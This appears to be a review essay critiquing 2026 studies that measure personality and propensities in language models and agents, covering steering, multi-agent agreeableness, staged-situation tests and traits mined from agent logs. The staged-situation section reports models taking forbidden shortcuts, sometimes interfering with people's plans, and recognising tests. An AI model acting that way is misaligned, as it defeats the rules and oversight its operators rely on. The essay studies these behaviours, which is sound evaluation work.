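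A peaked response curve could explain losses at both extremes if the unsteered model were already near the ideal level. But there is no obvious reason why logic puzzles would require a moderate level of all five traits. The results on IFEval, a test of following instructions, don't fit this explanation either, because both extremes of every trait raised average accuracy, by 10.9 to 15.1 points. If propensities caused these gains, the unsteered model would have to be at a low point between two better extremes for all five traits. A more likely cause is something that all the interventions share, such as a change in the format of the answers.

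Comparing the two extremes removes any effect they share equally, but the differences in the table could still come from damage if suppressing a trait disrupts the network more than boosting it does. Chen and colleagues tested only the unsteered models and the ten personality settings. They did not disturb the same number of randomly chosen neurons by the same amount, which would show how much accuracy a model loses without any change in personality. In the Qwen family, the effects on reasoning were largest at 7 billion parameters and much smaller at 14 billion, so they may be smaller still in leading models.

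Chen and colleagues also tried to predict which personas would help on a new question. They found the most similar earlier question and selected every persona that had solved it. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, this method scored 78.67%, compared with 54.10% for the best single persona. But they counted the method as correct if any of the selected personas solved the new question. By that standard, five independent random guesses at a four-option question would succeed 76% of the time, so the result is not evidence that the method can pick the right persona.

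Some tendencies are also hard to strengthen by steering. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steered 53 traits in two open-weight models and had a judge model rate how strongly each answer showed the trait. All nine traits related to working as an agent, including resourcefulness and pursuit of goals, scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering, and the strongest steering raised them by only 2 to 4 points on average. Exaggeration, false statements and flattery increased the most. Zeng and colleagues only increased traits and did not measure task success, so we don't know whether less goal-oriented agents would do worse.

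### Personality in teams of agents

*When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) used prompts to change the agreeableness of agents that work together or negotiate. In the low setting, the prompts described every agent as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish", along with four similar adjectives. In coding and research, a judge model counted the milestones each team reached. In bargaining, the outcome was the share of negotiations that ended in agreement.

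Each cell shows the result without a personality prompt, with a prompt for low agreeableness, and with a milder prompt describing the agents as direct, candid and sceptical of consensus.

| Model | Coding milestones | Research milestones | Bargaining agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.1 / 9.5 / 10.6 | 10.5 / 3.5 / 8.9 | 37% / 1% / 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 / 12.4 / 10.0 | 10.5 / 10.8 / 12.8 | 31% / 0% / 10% |
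| Grok-3 | 14.2 / 10.9 / 11.9 | 17.0 / 11.8 / 12.4 | 0% throughout |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 / 8.8 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 5.8 / 6.1 | 18% / 0% / 7% |

Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different starting figures, including 10.7 for DeepSeek's coding and 40% for Claude's bargaining.

Low agreeableness almost eliminated agreements in bargaining and greatly reduced research milestones for three of the four models. In coding, only Grok-3's decline was statistically significant. Keluskar and colleagues suggest that bad communication does less harm in coding because code has to meet formal requirements however the agents talk to each other. That is plausible, but three of the four models did somewhat worse at coding, and a test with only five tasks could easily have missed a moderate loss.

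The bargaining results are better evidence of a changed propensity than the steering results. GPT-4o's disagreeable agents could still negotiate, since they moved away from their opening offer in 90% of negotiations, almost as often as ordinary agents (95%). But they accepted an offer in only 1%. Keluskar and colleagues also told some agents never to accept. These agents changed their offers less often than disagreeable agents with GPT-4o (63% against 90%) but more often with DeepSeek (87% against 47%), so low agreeableness was not just another way of telling the agents to refuse.

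The milder prompt reduced agreements less, which Keluskar and colleagues take as a sign that hostile adjectives exaggerate the effect of the trait. The milder prompt may also describe a weaker form of the trait, since an agent can be candid without being selfish. Separating the two explanations would require hostile and neutral prompts that people rate as equally disagreeable.

Agreement is also an incomplete measure of success in bargaining. Highly agreeable agents reached agreement much more often, in 71% of negotiations for GPT-4o and 60% for Claude. But a buyer who accepts any price always reaches agreement and often overpays. Counting agreements penalises agents for being too disagreeable but never for being too agreeable, just as a benchmark of harmful requests penalises models only for refusing too little. Scoring each side by the value of its deal could show that success is highest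 at a moderate level of agreeableness.

The effect of a trait on a team can also depend on which agent has it. One disagreeable agent in the lead position reduced a GPT-4o team's research milestones from 10.5 to 9.7, but the same agent in the second position reduced them to 4.2. Keluskar and colleagues call this a pilot, and the pattern varied between models. If the effect of position is confirmed, averaging the agents' traits would not be enough to forecast a team's success.

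### Staged situations

Safety researchers often measure propensities by giving a model a chance to do something its users would not approve of. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied twelve features of eleven such situations, including whether the model's goals conflicted with those of the people it worked for. This approach fits Voudouris and colleagues' incentive definition.

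Järviniemi and colleagues used 628,653 samples from 23 models to estimate how much each feature multiplies the odds of an unsanctioned act. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or 33% to 50%. Conflicting goals and direct instructions had some of the largest effects. Features that should matter to a strategic system, such as human oversight, explained about as much of the behaviour as other features did.

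The researchers emphasise these relative effects because changes in behaviour help to tell explanations apart. For example, a model that interferes with people's plans may be protecting itself, or the test may be one that would push it into almost any behaviour. Removing the threat to the model helps to show which explanation is right. The absolute rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Unsanctioned acts were so rare at first that the researchers had to adjust the situations to produce more of them, and some models recognised that they were being tested.

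*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models office and computing tasks that had an approved procedure and a shortcut. The rules forbade the shortcut in most versions of the tasks. The models took it in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). They took it in 37 of 210 runs when the approved procedure could not work, compared with 4 of 210 in the standard version.

These rates do not predict success. When the approved procedure worked, the models completed 98.9% of the tasks, even though some took shortcuts far more often than others. When it was blocked, they completed 12.0%, and a model that followed the rules had to leave the task unfinished. A grader who looks only at completion would count this as a failure, but one who considers the rules might count it as the right choice. To predict success from these rates, we also need to know what the grader rewards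 and whether the model can do the task.

### Traits in recorded behaviour

Agents leave detailed records of their messages and commands, and often of their reasoning. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) searched such records for stable traits without deciding in advance which ones to expect. For their method, A-B-D (Agent Behavioral-Data), they took 345,667 runs from public benchmarks, removed unsuitable ones, such as very short or incomplete runs, and kept at most 30 for each combination of model, task type and scaffold. This left 27,803 runs by 80 models.

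They described each run with 318 features. A language model labelled every step with kinds of behaviour such as planning, reasoning or executing. From these labels come 211 features, which record how often each kind occurs, which kinds occur together, which tend to follow which, and when in the run they occur. The other 107 features describe the agent's wording, such as its use of pronouns.

An agent may plan more because its task or scaffold requires it, so Zhao and colleagues split each feature into parts:

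y = μ + α + β + γ + e.

Here y is the feature's value in one run and μ is a constant. α, β and γ are the effects of the task type, the scaffold and the model, and e is the remainder. They subtracted α and β, leaving the differences between models and the variation between runs.

They then kept only the features that passed three tests:

- **Stability:** averages from two random halves of a model's runs on one type of task had to agree, with a reliability of at least 0.7.
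- **Consistency:** differences between models on one type of task had to carry over to others, with an average correlation of at least 0.3.
- **Discriminability:** at least 10% of the remaining variance had to lie between models.

Of the 318 features, 179 passed the first test, 118 also passed the second, and 79 passed all three. Factor analysis reduced these to six traits. The table shows how each correlates with a model's average success and its release date.

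| Trait | What a high-scoring agent does | Success | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next step almost every time | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has seen before acting | 0.06 | -0.24 |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences, not terse notes | 0.00 | -0.36 |
| Responsible | Uses words like "we", "you" and "please" | -0.31 | -0.68 |
| Energetic | Narrates its checks with remarks like "Great" | -0.20 | -0.53 |
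| Absolutist | Uses words like "never" and "always" | -0.11 | -0.06 |

The names can be misleading. For example, "Responsible" measures polite, collaborative wording, so its negative correlation with success does not mean that agents fail when they take responsibility for their work.

The traits are stable enough to describe models. When Zhao and colleagues left out each of the twelve types of task in turn, the planful and deliberate factors reappeared almost unchanged. The traits are less useful for predicting a single run, because only 24% of the variance in the share of an agent's behaviour that is planning lies between models, and the rest lies between runs of the same model.

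The labels behind the planful trait are also unreliable. Zhao and colleagues compared them with one person's labels on 56 steps. Agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and only 0.22 for planning. The language model labelled 22 steps as planning, while the person labelled 11. Random mistakes would mostly weaken the correlations, but some mistakes may favour particular models. For example, a model that plans in hidden reasoning will seem less planful than one that writes out every step.

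Recorded behaviour also agrees poorly with questionnaires. The energetic trait, the closest match for extraversion, correlates at only 0.07 with self-reported extraversion. The strongest correlation among the matched pairs, between responsible wording and agreeableness, has a size of 0.20 but is in the opposite direction from expected. In people, self-reports correlate with matching behaviour at around 0.30. This supports Han and colleagues' doubts, although part of the gap may exist because cheerful remarks during a coding task are a poor measure of extraversion.

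### Whether planning explains success

Zhao and colleagues conclude that planfulness "directly aids task success", but a correlation of 0.38 can't establish this. Planfulness accounts for about 14% of the variance in average success between models. Newer models are both more planful and generally more capable, so capability could produce the correlation even if planning made no difference.

We can estimate how much of the correlation would remain between models of the same age. If r is the correlation between a trait and success, d the correlation between the trait and release date, and s the correlation between release date and success, the remaining correlation is

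(r − ds) / √((1 − d²)(1 − s²)).

Zhao and colleagues do not report s. The table shows the result for three possible values.

| Release date and success | Planful and success | Responsible and success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.29 | -0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

The link between planning and success shrinks but stays positive. The link between responsible wording and success disappears when s is about 0.46 and then reverses, so agents that use such wording may succeed less often only because they tend to be older.

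Release date is a rough proxy for capability, since companies release small, weak models alongside large, strong ones. A direct measure of capability would probably correlate more strongly with success. If it correlated with success at 0.9 and with planfulness at 0.42, controlling for it would reduce the link between planfulness and success to almost zero.

The measure of success has problems too. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the behavioural features for task and scaffold, but they used each model's raw average for success. A model tested on harder benchmarks would therefore seem less successful. They also balanced successful and failed runs in their sample. If they calculated success from that sample, as the paper implies, the averages are closer to 50% than the models' real success rates are.

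A correlation also can't show whether an agent can deliberate too much. It measures only how well a straight line fits, so it can be zero even if success rises with deliberation up to a point and then falls. Deliberation correlates with success at 0.06, which could mean that it doesn't matter or that both too little and too much of it cause failure. The work on overthinking in agents makes the second possibility worth testing.

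### Testing whether traits improve forecasts for agents

A better analysis would compare runs on the same task, because differences in task difficulty can make persistence look harmful. In *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of 19 coding agents, each agent's failed runs tend to be longer than its successful ones across different tasks, because hard tasks cause both long runs and failures. But among different agents' runs on the same task, the successful ones tend to be longer.

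*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that twelve features of an agent's behaviour, such as repetition and checking work before finishing, predict success with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.74. Features that record which skills the agent used reach only 0.48 to 0.56. But the behaviour comes from the same run as the outcome, so repetition could be a result of low capability, as when an agent gets stuck on a task it cannot solve. To forecast success before a run starts, the evaluator has to measure the trait in other runs.

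The forecast also needs a strong baseline. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) uses the same model's failure rate on other attempts at the task, then measures how much the behaviour in the current run adds to the prediction. The failure rate excludes the current run so that the run's outcome isn't used to predict itself. A new task has no earlier attempts, so the baseline would have to combine the agent's ability with a difficulty estimated from the task, as Ge and colleagues do.

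Their formula already counts any constant benefit from planning as ability, so a planfulness score can improve its forecasts only if the effect of planning differs between tasks. We could represent this by adding a term:

P = σ(θ_m + θ_s − β + ctq).

As before, θ_m and θ_s are the abilities of the language model and the scaffold, and β is the task's difficulty. The new term multiplies the model's planfulness, t, by q, a rating of how much planning helps or hurts performance on the task. The constant c sets the strength of the effect.

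Suppose ability and difficulty cancel out and c is 0.5. On a task where planning helps (q = 1), a planful agent with t = 1 has a 62% chance of success and a hasty one with t = −1 has a 38% chance. On a task where planning hurts (q = −1), the chances are reversed. Over an equal mix of the two, both agents succeed half the time, so planfulness would have no correlation with average success even though it affects the chance of success on every task. This term assumes that more planning always helps or always hurts on a given task. For tasks where both too little and too much planning hurt, the term would need to be a curve that peaks in an ideal range.

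Evaluators could test the idea by measuring planfulness on one set of tasks and rating q for a second set before any agent attempts it. They could then compare forecasts on the second set with and without the new term, using shuffled planfulness scores as a control.

New models require a separate test because they have no record of success from which to estimate their ability. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) uses a suitable design. It predicts the success rate of each of 100 held-out models from other models that behave similarly, and also from models of similar size or from the same family. Planfulness could improve such forecasts even if its effect were the same on every task, but a test of this would have to include size, family and release date as predictors. Otherwise, planfulness might help only because it indicates which models are newer.
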